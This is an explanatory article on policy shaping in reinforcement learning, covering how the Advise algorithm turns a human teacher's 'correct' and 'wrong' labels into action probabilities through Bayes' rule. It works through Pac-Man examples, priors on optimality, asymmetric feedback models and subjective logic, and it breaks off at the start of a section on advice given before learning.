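# Policy shaping: reinforcement learning with a model of a human teacher's feedback

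## Background: an agent that learns from reward while a person comments

Policy shaping is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns a task by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. A person watches the agent and labels some of its actions "correct" or "wrong". The agent uses each label as evidence about which action is best in that situation and adjusts its choices accordingly, but the labels don't change its reward. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues introduced the method in *Policy Shaping* (2013), along with Advise, an algorithm that uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each action is the best one. They wanted people with no technical training to be able to help a machine learn, even if those people comment only occasionally and are sometimes wrong.

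### States, actions and rewards

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement-learning task as a Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state s and the agent picks an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′, with a probability that depends only on s and a, and the agent receives a reward r. Griffith and colleagues used a small version of Pac-Man, played on a 5×5 grid with two food pellets and one ghost. A state consists of Pac-Man's position, the ghost's position and direction, and the pellets still on the board. The actions are to move north, south, east or west. Pac-Man earns 10 points for each pellet and 500 for clearing the board, and loses 500 for running into the ghost and 1 for every time step.

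A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return, which is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … over the steps to come. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a win worth 500 points ten steps ahead counts for about 174 now; with γ = 0.99, it counts for about 452.

Most of the work on policy shaping rests on Q-values. Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the discounted return if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can from then on. In the standard algorithm, Q-learning, the agent corrects this estimate after every step:

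Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state. The term in square brackets is the difference between the return the agent now estimates (the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action) and the return it had expected. The learning rate α sets how much of that difference each update corrects.

### From Q-values to action probabilities

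An agent that always took the action with the highest Q-value would tend to settle on the first thing that worked. The agent has to try other actions too, so it needs a rule for turning Q-values into probabilities.

Suppose Pac-Man is at a junction with open corridors on all four sides. From its games so far, the agent has learned these probabilities for the four moves: north 0.1, west 0.6, east 0.2, south 0.1. They form its value-based policy at the junction, written π_R because they come from reward. The best move is actually north. The agent could have arrived at these probabilities in two ways.

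One is Boltzmann exploration, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q/τ):

Pr(a) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/τ)

The temperature τ sets how strongly the agent favours high Q-values. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) tested Advise with 26 volunteers and set τ to 1.5. At that temperature, the four probabilities follow from small differences in Q-value: west's is 2.7 points above north's, and east's is 1.0 above north's. A win brings 500 points, so a lead of 2.7 is tiny, and a few more games could reverse it. If τ were 15, the same Q-values would give west a probability of only 0.28.

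The other way is Bayesian Q-learning, which Griffith and colleagues used. The agent stores a probability distribution for each Q-value, which shows how uncertain the agent is about it. Dearden, Friedman and Russell, in *Bayesian Q-learning* (1998), assume that the return from an action follows a normal distribution with an unknown mean, which is the Q-value, and an unknown precision (the inverse of the variance). The agent represents its uncertainty about both with a normal-gamma distribution, which takes four numbers for each state and action. To get action probabilities, the agent draws one possible Q-value for each move, records which move has the highest, and repeats this many times. If west has the highest value in 600 of 1,000 rounds, its probability is 0.6. A move that the agent has rarely tried has a wide distribution, so it sometimes has the highest value even when its average is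 low, and the agent keeps trying it until the evidence is clearer.

Under Bayesian Q-learning, 0.6 is the agent's own estimate of the probability that west is the best move. Under Boltzmann exploration, 0.6 is how often the agent chooses west, and changing the temperature changes that frequency even if the agent's knowledge stays the same. But Dearden and colleagues point out that counting wins, as Bayesian Q-learning does, ignores the margin, so two moves can split the rounds 60 to 40 whether the difference in their value is trivial or large. Bayesian Q-learning also tends to stop exploring too early, and Griffith and colleagues had to add a parameter and tune it by hand to correct for this.

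### Why reward alone is slow at first

At the junction, the agent tries north once in ten visits. A visit means a return to the same state, with the ghost in the same square and facing the same way, so ten visits can take many games.

Q-learning is also slow to pass rewards back to earlier moves. Suppose all Q-values start at zero, and take α = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the settings Cederborg and colleagues used. The first time Pac-Man wins, the Q-value of the final move rises from 0 to about 25. The win doesn't affect the Q-value of the move before it until the agent passes through the same two states again, when that value rises to about 1. The Q-values of moves further back still don't reflect the win. Q-learning does eventually reach the true values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, but this guarantee gives little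 information about the first few hundred games.

Larger tasks require even more experience. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) reports that basic methods may need millions of samples. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (Dagenais and David, 2025), whose agents learn sequences of changes to software models, observes that improvement often comes too late to be useful, especially where early mistakes have serious consequences. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) still lists sparse and delayed rewards among the field's central obstacles. A person who can see that north is the right direction could save the agent much of this trial and error.

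### What a person can tell the agent

A person can help a learning agent in several ways, which differ in how much information they give the agent and how much effort they require from the person. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, Najar and Chetouani (2020) distinguish mainly between demonstrations, in which the teacher performs the task, and advice, which the teacher can give without performing it.

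At the junction, a teacher gives a demonstration by taking the controls and playing on from there. This shows the best move here and at the squares that follow, but the teacher has to be able to play. Action advice, such as "go north", gives the best move for this one state before the agent moves. A label comes afterwards and concerns only the move just made. If Pac-Man has gone west, a reliable "wrong" rules out west and leaves three candidates, and the teacher can confirm north only if the agent happens to try it. Najar and Chetouani therefore place evaluative feedback, their term for labels and similar ratings, close to autonomous learning on their scale. The agent still has to explore, although it can stop once it has tried the right action and the teacher has confirmed it.

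With pairwise preferences, the teacher watches two stretches of play and says which was better. A learning algorithm then infers a reward function from many comparisons. A single comparison does not show which move made one stretch better than the other.

Feedback can also take intermediate forms. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) describes systems in which a person scores the agent while watching it. The early system TAMER accepts scores of −1, 0 or 1, while the recent GUIDE accepts any value from −1 to 1. *CueLearner* (2025) uses relative feedback, which indicates how the agent should change its action, and presents it as more informative than a score and less work than a demonstration.

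In the model of Griffith and colleagues, a label indicates whether the agent's action was the best one available, so a teacher who labels accurately has to know the best action. Labeling only saves the teacher the work of expressing that action. The usual argument for labels, that the teacher only has to press one of two buttons, therefore somewhat overstates the effort they save.

### How the idea arose

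The first systems of this kind treated a person's approval as an additional reward. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2001), in *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*, built Cobot, a program that ran in the text-based chat world LambdaMOO. Every few minutes Cobot chose among nine actions, such as raising a topic, introducing two users, or keeping quiet. Users could type commands to reward or punish it. Hugs and spankings also counted, but with less weight. In five months Cobot collected 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, and it learned the preferences of users who had clear ones.

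This approach assumes that people use a reward button the way the algorithm expects. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal tested this assumption in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006) by having 18 people train a simulated kitchen robot to bake a cake. Although the instructions described the signal as feedback, 15 of the 18 rewarded an empty bowl or tray sitting on the shelf, which makes sense only as a hint about what to pick up next. The robot's Q-learning algorithm could not interpret rewards as hints, so it credited them to what the robot had already done.

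Later work used feedback more directly to choose actions. Thomaz and Breazeal made negative feedback trigger an "undo", which returned the agent to its previous state. W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, who had created TAMER, let feedback alter which action the agent selected. *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018) credits these two pairs with showing that criticism is more efficient as information about the policy than as reward. Griffith and four colleagues, including Isbell and Thomaz, objected that both pairs still turned the person's remark into a reward or a value first. They instead treated the remark as a statement about the action, without converting it to a number.

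### Other things called policy shaping

The term "policy shaping" is used in several senses. Najar and Chetouani sort methods by where advice enters the learning process: the reward function, the value function, the policy, or the final decision. They use "policy shaping" for all methods in which advice enters at the policy. These include Advise, but also methods that use instructions and methods that have no model of the teacher. Dagenais and David use the term even more loosely, applying it first to every strategy for incorporating guidance and then, in the same paragraph, to one of the four kinds.

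Arzate Cruz and Igarashi reserve the term "policy shaping" for action advice that updates the policy. They would move most methods based on "good" and "bad" labels into another category, guided exploration, because such methods generally rule out an action labeled "bad". That description doesn't fit Advise, which makes an action less probable after a "wrong" but never removes it.

The sense of "policy shaping" most likely to mislead comes from *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), where it means a teaching strategy. The teacher praises a mediocre action because it improves on the learner's earlier behaviour, then criticises the same action once the learner has adopted it. Suppose north is the best move at a junction, but Pac-Man has always gone south. The teacher might praise a first move east, then criticise that move once Pac-Man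 makes it regularly. MacGlashan and colleagues state that this strategy has no connection with the method of Griffith and colleagues. A later survey, *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), adds to the confusion by calling MacGlashan and colleagues' learning algorithm, COACH, a policy shaping method and renaming the teacher's strategy "policy dependent shaping".

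### A teacher who is sometimes silent and sometimes wrong

Griffith and colleagues describe the teacher with two numbers. The feedback rate, L, is the probability that the teacher comments on an action. The consistency, C, is the probability that a label is correct. A flawless teacher has C = 1. At C = 0.5 the labels are random and carry no information, and at C = 0 they are always wrong.

If L = 0.5 and C = 0.8, and Pac-Man goes west from the junction 100 times, the teacher comments on about 50 of these moves. North is the best move, so the true label for west is "wrong". The agent receives that label about 40 times and "correct" about 10 times. Griffith and colleagues attribute such errors to noise in the channel, meaning that the teacher knows the right answer but the agent sometimes receives the wrong signal. Cederborg and colleagues, who set C to 0.7 for their volunteers, attribute them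 to the teacher's own judgement, but the arithmetic is the same either way.

The agent at the junction has none of this information about north. It will probably go west, as it does six times in ten, and if the teacher comments, the label will probably be "wrong". The agent's own games then favor west, and the only evidence against west is a single label from a teacher it treats as fallible.

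## From labels to probabilities: the feedback model in Advise

If a teacher who is right 80% of the time calls west "wrong" once, the agent should doubt west without ruling it out. Advise calculates how much. With a consistency C of 0.8, the teacher would call west "wrong" 20% of the time if it were an optimal move at this junction and 80% of the time if it weren't. If the agent considered both possibilities equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.2 that west is optimal.

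### The probability that one action is optimal

Over many games the teacher may comment on the same move in the same state several times. Suppose west has received u "correct" labels and v "wrong" labels, and that each label is right or wrong independently of the others. The probability of these labels is then proportional to

C^u · (1 − C)^v if west is optimal, and

C^v · (1 − C)^u if it is not.

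Both expressions should also include a factor for the number of orders in which the labels could have arrived, but the factor is the same in both and cancels. The feedback rate L cancels too, provided the teacher is as likely to comment on a good move as on a bad one. With even prior odds, Bayes' rule gives

Pr(optimal) = C^u (1 − C)^v / [ C^u (1 − C)^v + C^v (1 − C)^u ]

Dividing the top and bottom by C^v (1 − C)^v leaves only the net label count, Δ = u − v:

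Pr(optimal) = C^Δ / [ C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ ]

This is the first of Griffith and colleagues' two formulas. For C = 0.8, net counts of 1, 2 and 3 give probabilities of 0.80, 0.94 and 0.985. A net count of −1 gives 0.20, as in the example of west, and a net count of zero leaves the probability at 0.5.

### What one label is worth

The formula is easier to read in terms of odds, meaning the probability that the action is optimal divided by the probability that it isn't. The odds are (C / (1 − C))^Δ, so their logarithm is

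ln(odds) = Δ · ln(C / (1 − C))

Each "correct" adds ln(C / (1 − C)) to the log-odds and each "wrong" subtracts the same amount. At C = 0.8 this amount is ln 4, about 1.39, so each label multiplies or divides the odds by 4. Successive "correct" labels raise the probability by smaller steps (from 0.5 to 0.80, then 0.94, then 0.985), but every label counts equally as evidence.

The weight falls quickly as the teacher becomes less reliable. Three net "correct" labels from a teacher with C = 0.8 bring the odds to 64 to 1. At C = 0.7, the value that Cederborg and colleagues assumed for their volunteers, the agent needs five net labels to reach those odds. At C = 0.55, the least reliable teacher that Griffith and colleagues simulated, it needs 21.

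Only the difference between the two counts matters, so ten "correct" labels and eight "wrong" ones have the same effect as two "correct" labels alone. The eight pairs of opposite labels cancel because the agent has fixed C in advance. A 10-to-8 split would normally suggest that the teacher is close to guessing, since a teacher who is right 80% of the time should produce a more lopsided split, but the agent can't use the labels to revise C.

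At C = 0.5 the weight is ln 1 = 0, so the agent learns as it would without a teacher. As C approaches 1 the weight grows without limit, and at C = 1 a single label makes the agent certain whether a move is right. If the same move in the same state then received both labels, which a flawless teacher would never give, both likelihoods would be zero and Bayes' rule would return 0 divided by 0. Griffith and colleagues define C as strictly between 0 and 1, which avoids this problem.

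When C is below 0.5, the weight is negative, so a "correct" counts against the action. At C = 0.2, one "correct" lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.2, exactly as a "wrong" does at C = 0.8. A teacher who is always wrong is therefore as useful as one who is always right, if the agent knows which kind it has. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) reports this symmetry in simulation. Its agent estimated C as it learned and did about as well with a teacher at C = 0.2 as with one at C = 0.8.

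### Exactly one optimal action

The first formula treats each move separately. A "correct" label for north raises the probability that north is optimal and leaves west, east and south at 0.5, because the formula allows several moves to be optimal at once. With four moves, there are 16 possible combinations of optimal and non-optimal moves.

Griffith and colleagues' second formula assumes that the teacher has exactly one optimal action in mind, which reduces the 16 combinations to four. Take the hypothesis that north is the one. The labels for north then have probability C^u (1 − C)^v, using north's counts, while the labels for each other move have probability C^v (1 − C)^u, using that move's counts. Multiplying these together and dropping the factors that are the same under all four hypotheses gives the feedback policy:

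π_F(a) ∝ C^Δ(a) · (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to": the agent calculates this value for each action and then divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. The formula becomes simpler after dividing every value by (1 − C) raised to the sum of all the net counts, including that of a itself. This divisor is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect the final probabilities:

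π_F(a) ∝ (C / (1 − C))^Δ(a)

Suppose the only label at the junction is a "correct" for north, with C = 0.8. North gets a weight of 4 and the other moves get 1 each, so the probabilities are 4/7 for north and 1/7 for each of the others. If the only label is instead a "wrong" for west, west gets a weight of 1/4 and the others get 1 each. West's probability then falls from 1/4 to 1/13, and that of each other move rises from 1/4 to 4/13.

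| Labels at the junction (C = 0.8) | First formula: north, west, east, south | Second formula: north, west, east, south |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| One "correct" for north | 0.80, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.57, 0.14, 0.14, 0.14 |
| Three "correct" for north | 0.985, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.955, 0.015, 0.015, 0.015 |
| One "wrong" for west | 0.50, 0.20, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.31, 0.08, 0.31, 0.31 |

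The simplified formula has the same form as Boltzmann exploration, with the net label count in place of the Q-value and 1 / ln(C / (1 − C)) as the temperature. A reliable teacher means a low temperature, so the agent strongly favors the moves with the highest net label counts. At C = 0.5 the temperature is infinite and all moves are equally likely.

Researchers use both formulas under the name Advise. Griffith and colleagues ran their experiments with the second, the only one in the shorter version of their paper. Yamagata and colleagues also use it, and *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) uses its simplified form. Cederborg and colleagues use the first formula and note that it gives every action a probability of 0.5 before any labels arrive. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*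 (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) presents only the first formula and calls the result the agent's policy. The values aren't quite a policy until the agent divides them by their total, because they don't add up to 1. With no labels, for example, the four moves at the junction get 0.5 each.

### The dispute over the two formulas

In the published reviews of the 2013 paper, a reviewer complains that the two formulas contradict each other. Griffith and colleagues introduce the first by saying that an action's probability of being optimal doesn't depend on the labels given to other actions, but the second formula uses those labels.

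This criticism of the text is fair, since the paper states the independence assumption as if it held generally, then drops it a few lines later. But the two formulas are mathematically compatible. If p(a) is the probability from the first formula, the second is proportional to p(a) / (1 − p(a)), which is what the first implies once the agent also knows that exactly one action is optimal. They are two models of the same labels, and a user has to choose between them.

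Another reviewer thought it too strong to assume that people know only one optimal action, and asked what would happen if a teacher wavered between two. Griffith and colleagues replied that assuming a single optimum lets the agent learn more from each label, because "a yes to one action is a no to other actions". If a teacher does approve of several actions, those actions still become more likely than the rest, but more slowly. The first formula handles several optimal actions naturally but takes longer to single one out. They chose the second because they expected people to favor one action far more often, even where several are equally good.

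The arithmetic supports most of this. Suppose north and east are both optimal and each has received one "correct". The second formula gives them 0.4 each and the other two moves 0.1 each, so it still works when the teacher approves of both. The first formula's drawback is larger than the reply suggests. If the teacher only says "correct" to north, the other moves stay at 0.5 each, and north's share of the total cannot exceed 1 / 2.5, or 0.4. The agent can single out north only after the teacher has labeled the other moves "wrong".

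The second formula can favor a move just because the agent has tried it more often, a drawback the reply doesn't mention. Suppose north has a net count of 5 and east a net count of 3 for this reason alone. The first formula gives 0.999 and 0.985, so both moves are almost certainly fine. The second makes north 16 times as likely as east to be the single best move, though the two extra labels may only reflect the agent's habits.

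The original experiments couldn't show whether assuming a single optimal action matters, because Griffith and colleagues made the game fit that assumption. Where a state had several optimal actions, they took 10 points off the reward for all but one. Real teachers don't always have a favorite. In *Policy Shaping in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies*, Sahni, Harrison and colleagues asked ten people to comment on an agent with two equally short paths to its goal, one of them lined with pits, and four people had no preference between the paths.

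The same group then compared simulated teachers on tasks of this kind. In *Policy Shaping from Simulated Critique in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies* (2016), Sahni, Harrison and colleagues found that approving of every optimal action could slow the agent down. The agent's average reward stayed measurably below the optimum until game 177 when the teacher approved of both paths, but only until game 109 when the teacher approved of just the path beside the pits, even though that path is more dangerous for a beginner. Approving of every optimal action worked better in a larger grid where the agent started each game from a random square, because the agent then needed to know what to do everywhere. A teacher who sticks to one optimal action can therefore help on some tasks, but that doesn't make the assumption true of people.

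One reviewer also objected that counting labels turns them into values. Griffith and colleagues answered that they used Δ only to estimate how likely an action is to be the right choice, and never in the agent's estimates of future reward. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) still describes Advise as using feedback as a reward signal, although neither formula contains a reward.

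### What the model assumes about the teacher

Both formulas assume that a label refers to the action just taken. If the teacher reacts one step late, a "wrong" meant for moving west counts against Pac-Man's next action, in a different state. Griffith and colleagues left this problem for later work. Cederborg and colleagues reduced it in their experiment by making Pac-Man stand still for a moment after each move, which gave the volunteers time to respond. One of the 2013 reviewers suggested that late labels might be a reason to prefer Advise, since it already allows for mistakes. This is partly true, because a lower C makes the agent more cautious about every label, but it doesn't assign a late label to the right action.

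The model also assumes that a label depends only on whether the action is optimal. Under this assumption, the second-best move receives "wrong" as often as the worst one, and the teacher's standards don't change as the agent improves. MacGlashan and colleagues describe teachers whose standards change, and a reviewer of the 2013 paper raised the same concern, using the example of training a rat to pull a chain. The trainer first rewards the rat for approaching the chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. Griffith and colleagues replied that such feedback would still guide the agent's exploration, and that the agent would rely on what it had learned from reward once the feedback stopped.

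That reply relies heavily on the agent's own learning, because labels in Advise don't expire. If the teacher labels an early, clumsy action "correct" five times and then stops giving feedback, the odds for that action stay at 1,024 to 1 (with C = 0.8). The teacher would have to label it "wrong" five times to bring the odds back to even.

Advise also assumes that C is the same for every state, every action and both kinds of label. Sahni and colleagues relaxed the assumption about labels. Their agent assumed that an optimal action receives "good" with probability 0.7 and "bad" with probability 0.3, while a non-optimal action receives "good" with probability 0.2 and "bad" with probability 0.6. A "good" then multiplies the odds that the action is optimal by 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5, while a "bad" halves them. One label of each kind raises the odds by a factor of 1.75 instead of cancelling out, so the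 agent has to store both counts rather than only Δ. Yamagata and colleagues suggested estimating a separate C for different groups of states, which could reveal a teacher who is unreliable only in certain situations.

### Does enough feedback guarantee the right answer?

The model also assumes that the teacher's errors are independent of one another. Griffith and colleagues rely on this assumption when they argue that, as long as L is above zero and C is not 0.5, the agent will eventually have enough information to choose the optimal action with probability 1.0.

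The argument is sound if all the assumptions hold and the agent knows C. If north is optimal, a teacher with C = 0.8 gives it about 80 "correct" and 20 "wrong" labels out of 100, for a net count of about 60. Chance typically shifts this count by about 8. With more labels, the expected count grows in proportion to their number, while the chance variation grows only with the square root, so the probability that north is optimal approaches 1.

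Labeling errors don't average out if the teacher keeps making the same mistake. Suppose the teacher misjudges how the ghost moves and believes that west is the best move at the junction. More feedback then makes the agent more confident in the wrong move. After five "correct" labels for west and five "wrong" labels for north, the second formula gives odds of 4^10 to one, or about a million to one, for west over north.

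The overall value of C doesn't show whether a teacher's errors are concentrated in particular states. If the labels are spread evenly across states, a teacher with C = 0.8 might be right 80% of the time in every state, or always right in 80% of the states and always wrong in the rest. The first teacher eventually teaches the agent the best action everywhere, while the second teaches it the wrong action in a fifth of the states. For an agent that assumes C is above 0.5, the guarantee holds only if the teacher is right more than half the time about each action in each state.

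Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that independence is only an approximation, because a teacher who misjudges an action once may well misjudge it again. Errors are independent if they come from channel noise, such as a faulty button that garbles one label in five at random, but not if they come from a teacher's mistaken belief about the game.

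## What the model assumes about an action before anyone has commented

A teacher comments on only a small part of what an agent can do. In one experiment, Griffith and colleagues used a version of the road-crossing game Frogger with 33,360 states and five actions in each, which makes 166,800 state-action pairs. A person labeling one pair per second would need about 46 hours to cover them all once. The agent therefore has to compare a few labeled actions with many unlabeled ones. The result depends on the prior on optimality, p₀, the probability the feedback model gives to an action being optimal before any label has arrived.

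### The formula with a prior

The first Advise formula assumes even odds, or p₀ = 0.5. For any other prior, Bayes' rule gives

Pr(optimal) = p₀ C^Δ / [ p₀ C^Δ + (1 − p₀)(1 − C)^Δ ]

The odds now start at p₀ / (1 − p₀) instead of 1, and each label still multiplies or divides them by C / (1 − C), so a label changes the odds by the same factor whatever the prior. But under this formula the agent chooses actions in proportion to their probabilities, and the same factor can change a probability by a lot or a little. With C = 0.8, one "correct" label raises an action's probability from a prior of 0.05 to 0.17, and from a prior of 0.90 to 0.97.

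An unlabeled action stays at p₀. Dividing the formula by p₀ therefore shows how a labeled action compares with an unlabeled one. After a single "correct", the ratio is

C / [ p₀ C + (1 − p₀)(1 − C) ]

The denominator is the probability of a "correct" label when the agent has no information about the action beyond the prior. At p₀ = 0.9 it is 0.74, so a "correct" label was already likely and changes the agent's estimate only a little. For a "wrong" label, C and 1 − C are swapped.

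| Prior p₀ (C = 0.8) | Probability after one "correct" | Ratio to an unlabeled action | Probability after one "wrong" | Ratio to an unlabeled action | Highest ratio that praise can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.17 | 3.48 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 2.29 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.6 | 0.20 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 1.08 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 1.11 |

No probability can exceed 1, so a labeled action can be at most 1/p₀ times as probable as an unlabeled one, which gives the last column. Enough "wrong" labels, however, can bring that ratio arbitrarily close to zero. The higher the prior, the more the agent depends on criticism. At p₀ = 0.9, a hundred "correct" labels for north would make it only 11% more probable than an unlabeled move.

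The prior has no effect in a state without labels, because all four moves then have the same probability whatever the prior is, and the feedback model favors none of them. The prior matters most where the teacher has labeled only one or two moves, which is the usual situation.

### How many actions are optimal?

With four moves, a prior of 0.5 for each implies that two are optimal on average. Only four of the 16 combinations of optimal and non-optimal moves have exactly one optimal move. If north is the only good move at the junction, this prior gives the three unlabeled alternatives far too high a probability of being optimal. After one "correct" for north, the model chooses north with probability 35% under this prior, compared with 43% at p₀ = 0.25.

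With a prior of 0.25, the expected number of optimal moves is one. But if the moves are independent, there is a 32% chance that none is optimal, which is impossible because some move always has the highest value. The second Advise formula avoids this by assuming a single optimal move. Its prior is 1 divided by the number of actions, which is also 0.25 here, but praise for north lowers the probabilities of the other moves. After one "correct", north is 4 times as probable as an unlabeled move, compared with 2.29 times when the moves are independent.

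That ratio of 4 is C / (1 − C), and it doesn't depend on the number of actions. The prior cancels because it is the same for every action. The second formula therefore has the practical advantage that the user doesn't have to choose p₀, but it requires a strong assumption about the task.

The right prior depends on the task. In the smaller grids that Sahni and colleagues built, almost every state has one optimal action out of four, so a prior of 0.25 fits well. In the extended versions, 57 states have two optimal actions each, and 0.5 fits those states better. An agent can't know in advance which kind of task it faces, because it hasn't yet found the optimal actions.

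It is hard to tell how much this mattered in the experiment with volunteers. Cederborg and colleagues used a prior of 0.5 with four moves and C = 0.7, so one "correct" label made a move 1.4 times as probable as an unlabeled one. With a prior of 0.25 it would have been 1.75 times as probable, so the volunteers' praise would have counted for more. The volunteers had labeled short videos, and the agent then played 1,000 games using only those labels, so it must often have compared labeled moves with unlabeled ones. But Cederborg and colleagues suspect that the volunteers approved of several winning strategies. If so, 0.5 may have been close to right.

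Erskine and colleagues set the prior to 1 divided by the number of actions, and this choice shapes how they measure uncertainty. Their agent asks for labels on the actions it is least sure about. Shannon entropy, the standard measure for a yes-or-no question, is highest at a probability of 0.5. With four actions, however, 0.5 already means that the agent has good reason to prefer this action to the others, so they rescale the probability to make uncertainty highest at 0.25, where the agent has no reason to prefer any action. Another part of the same system uses the agent's value-based policy as the prior, so an action's credibility before the teacher comments depends on the agent's own experience. An agent that does this has to avoid counting the same prior twice when it combines its experience with the teacher's feedback.

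### When praise and criticism carry different weight

A more general model replaces C with four probabilities: those of "correct" and "wrong" for an optimal action, and the same two for a non-optimal one. After u "correct" labels and v "wrong" ones, the odds are

odds = p₀ / (1 − p₀) × [ Pr("correct" if optimal) / Pr("correct" if not) ]^u × [ Pr("wrong" if optimal) / Pr("wrong" if not) ]^v

The agent in the experiments of Sahni and colleagues used such a table:

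| | "Good" | "Bad" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal action | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Non-optimal action | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

With these numbers, it takes almost two "bad" labels to cancel one "good" label. Starting from a prior of 0.25, one "good" raises the probability to 0.54 and one "bad" lowers it to 0.14.

The second row, as printed, adds up to 0.8. The missing 0.2 may be a misprint or the probability of silence after a poor action, though the simulated teachers' silence was set separately, by a feedback rate of 0.3 for every action. If the row were scaled up to 0.25 and 0.75, "good" would multiply the odds by 2.8 instead of 3.5, and "bad" would divide them by 2.5 instead of 2, so praise and criticism would have nearly equal effects.

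The table also describes only the agent's assumptions. The simulated teachers followed their own rules and never called a non-optimal action good. Sahni and colleagues kept the table fixed in all their experiments, so their results compare teaching strategies under these weights but give no evidence that unequal weights work better than equal ones.

Real teachers praise and criticize at different rates. Loftin, Peng and colleagues classified 227 online sessions in which people trained a virtual agent (*Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, 2015). In 125 sessions the teacher responded to more than half of the correct actions but fewer than half of the incorrect ones. In 93 the teacher responded to most actions of both kinds. In only 6 did the teacher criticize often and praise little, and in the remaining 3 the teacher rarely responded at all.

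In the model that Loftin and colleagues propose, praise and criticism have equal weight even if the teacher gives one far more often than the other. The teacher first judges whether the action was correct, with some probability of error, and then decides whether to speak. Suppose the teacher misjudges 20% of actions, and speaks up after 90% of those that seem correct but only 10% of those that seem incorrect. A correct action then gets praise 72% of the time and criticism 2% of the time, while an incorrect action gets praise 18% of the time and criticism 8% of the time. Praise is 4 times as likely after a correct action, and criticism is 4 times as likely after an incorrect one, so both labels have the same weight as they would with a single C of 0.8. The difference in rates affects only what silence means, which an agent can also learn to interpret.

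Praise and criticism have unequal weight only if the teacher makes one kind of error more often than the other. For example, a teacher might often praise poor actions out of kindness but rarely criticize good ones. Criticism should then count for more than praise, whereas the table that Sahni and colleagues used gives more weight to praise.

The rates still matter for the choice of prior because the largest group of teachers in these sessions mostly gave praise, and an agent with a high prior learns little from praise. With p₀ = 0.9, such a teacher could comment for an hour and barely change what the agent does.

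### Subjective logic: stating the uncertainty separately

Dagenais and David (2024), in *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, object to representing ignorance by a probability of 0.5. An adviser who knows nothing about a square on a map still has to give a number, and by giving 0.5 the adviser claims that the square is equally likely to be good or bad. The agent can't distinguish this ignorance from an informed judgement that the chances are even.

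Their alternative is subjective logic, an extension of probabilistic logic in which an opinion consists of four numbers between 0 and 1: belief b, disbelief d, uncertainty u, and a base rate a, which plays the role of the prior. (In this notation u is no longer a count of labels.) The first three add up to 1. To turn an opinion into a probability, the agent calculates

probability = b + a · u

In the formula, u determines how much of the probability comes from the prior, or base rate. This ranges from none of it at u = 0 to all of it at u = 1, when the adviser has contributed nothing. Dagenais and David set the base rate to 1 divided by the number of actions, which is 0.25 for four moves.

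Their example is Frozen Lake, a grid on which a vehicle has to reach a goal without falling into holes. The adviser rates squares from −2 to +2, and the method derives the uncertainty, u, from the distance between the adviser and the square. On a 4×4 grid with the adviser in the bottom-left corner, the goal in the bottom-right corner is three steps away, half the maximum distance, so u = 0.5. A rating of +2 puts all the remaining weight on belief and gives a probability of 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.625. A hole at the same distance, rated −2, gets a probability of 0.125, while one five steps away gets 0.21. The top-right corner is at the maximum distance, so the adviser's rating of −1 leaves its probability at 0.25.

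The objection is sound against a prior of 0.5 but not against probability in general, since the general formula with p₀ = 0.25 also leaves an action at 0.25 if nobody has commented on it. Subjective logic adds a record of how much evidence supports a number, which Advise lacks because it stores only the net label count.

Most of this extra information disappears when the agent uses the advice. The agent first converts its own policy into opinions, treating each probability p as belief p, disbelief 1 − p and no uncertainty, even at the start, when it has learned nothing. It then merges the two opinions with a rule called belief constraint fusion, which Dagenais and David chose because the adviser and the agent form their views separately and don't compromise. When one side has zero uncertainty, the rule simplifies to

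new odds = p / (1 − p) × (b + u) / (d + u)

This is Bayes' rule again, with the agent's current policy as the prior, and the adviser's base rate no longer appears. A rating of +2 multiplies the odds by 1/u, and a rating of −2 multiplies them by u. Each has the same effect as one label from a teacher with C = 1 / (1 + u), so an uncertainty of 0.2 corresponds to C = 0.83 and an uncertainty of 0.8 to C = 0.56. With this fusion rule, the calculation is therefore close to the one in Advise, and subjective logic mainly gives people a clearer way to state their advice.

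The adviser also rates squares instead of moves, so one rating changes all the moves (up to four) that lead into that square. The agent merges the advice into its policy once, before it starts exploring. Later rewards can then overwrite the advice, whereas labels in Advise keep their full weight.

### Testing advice given before learning starts

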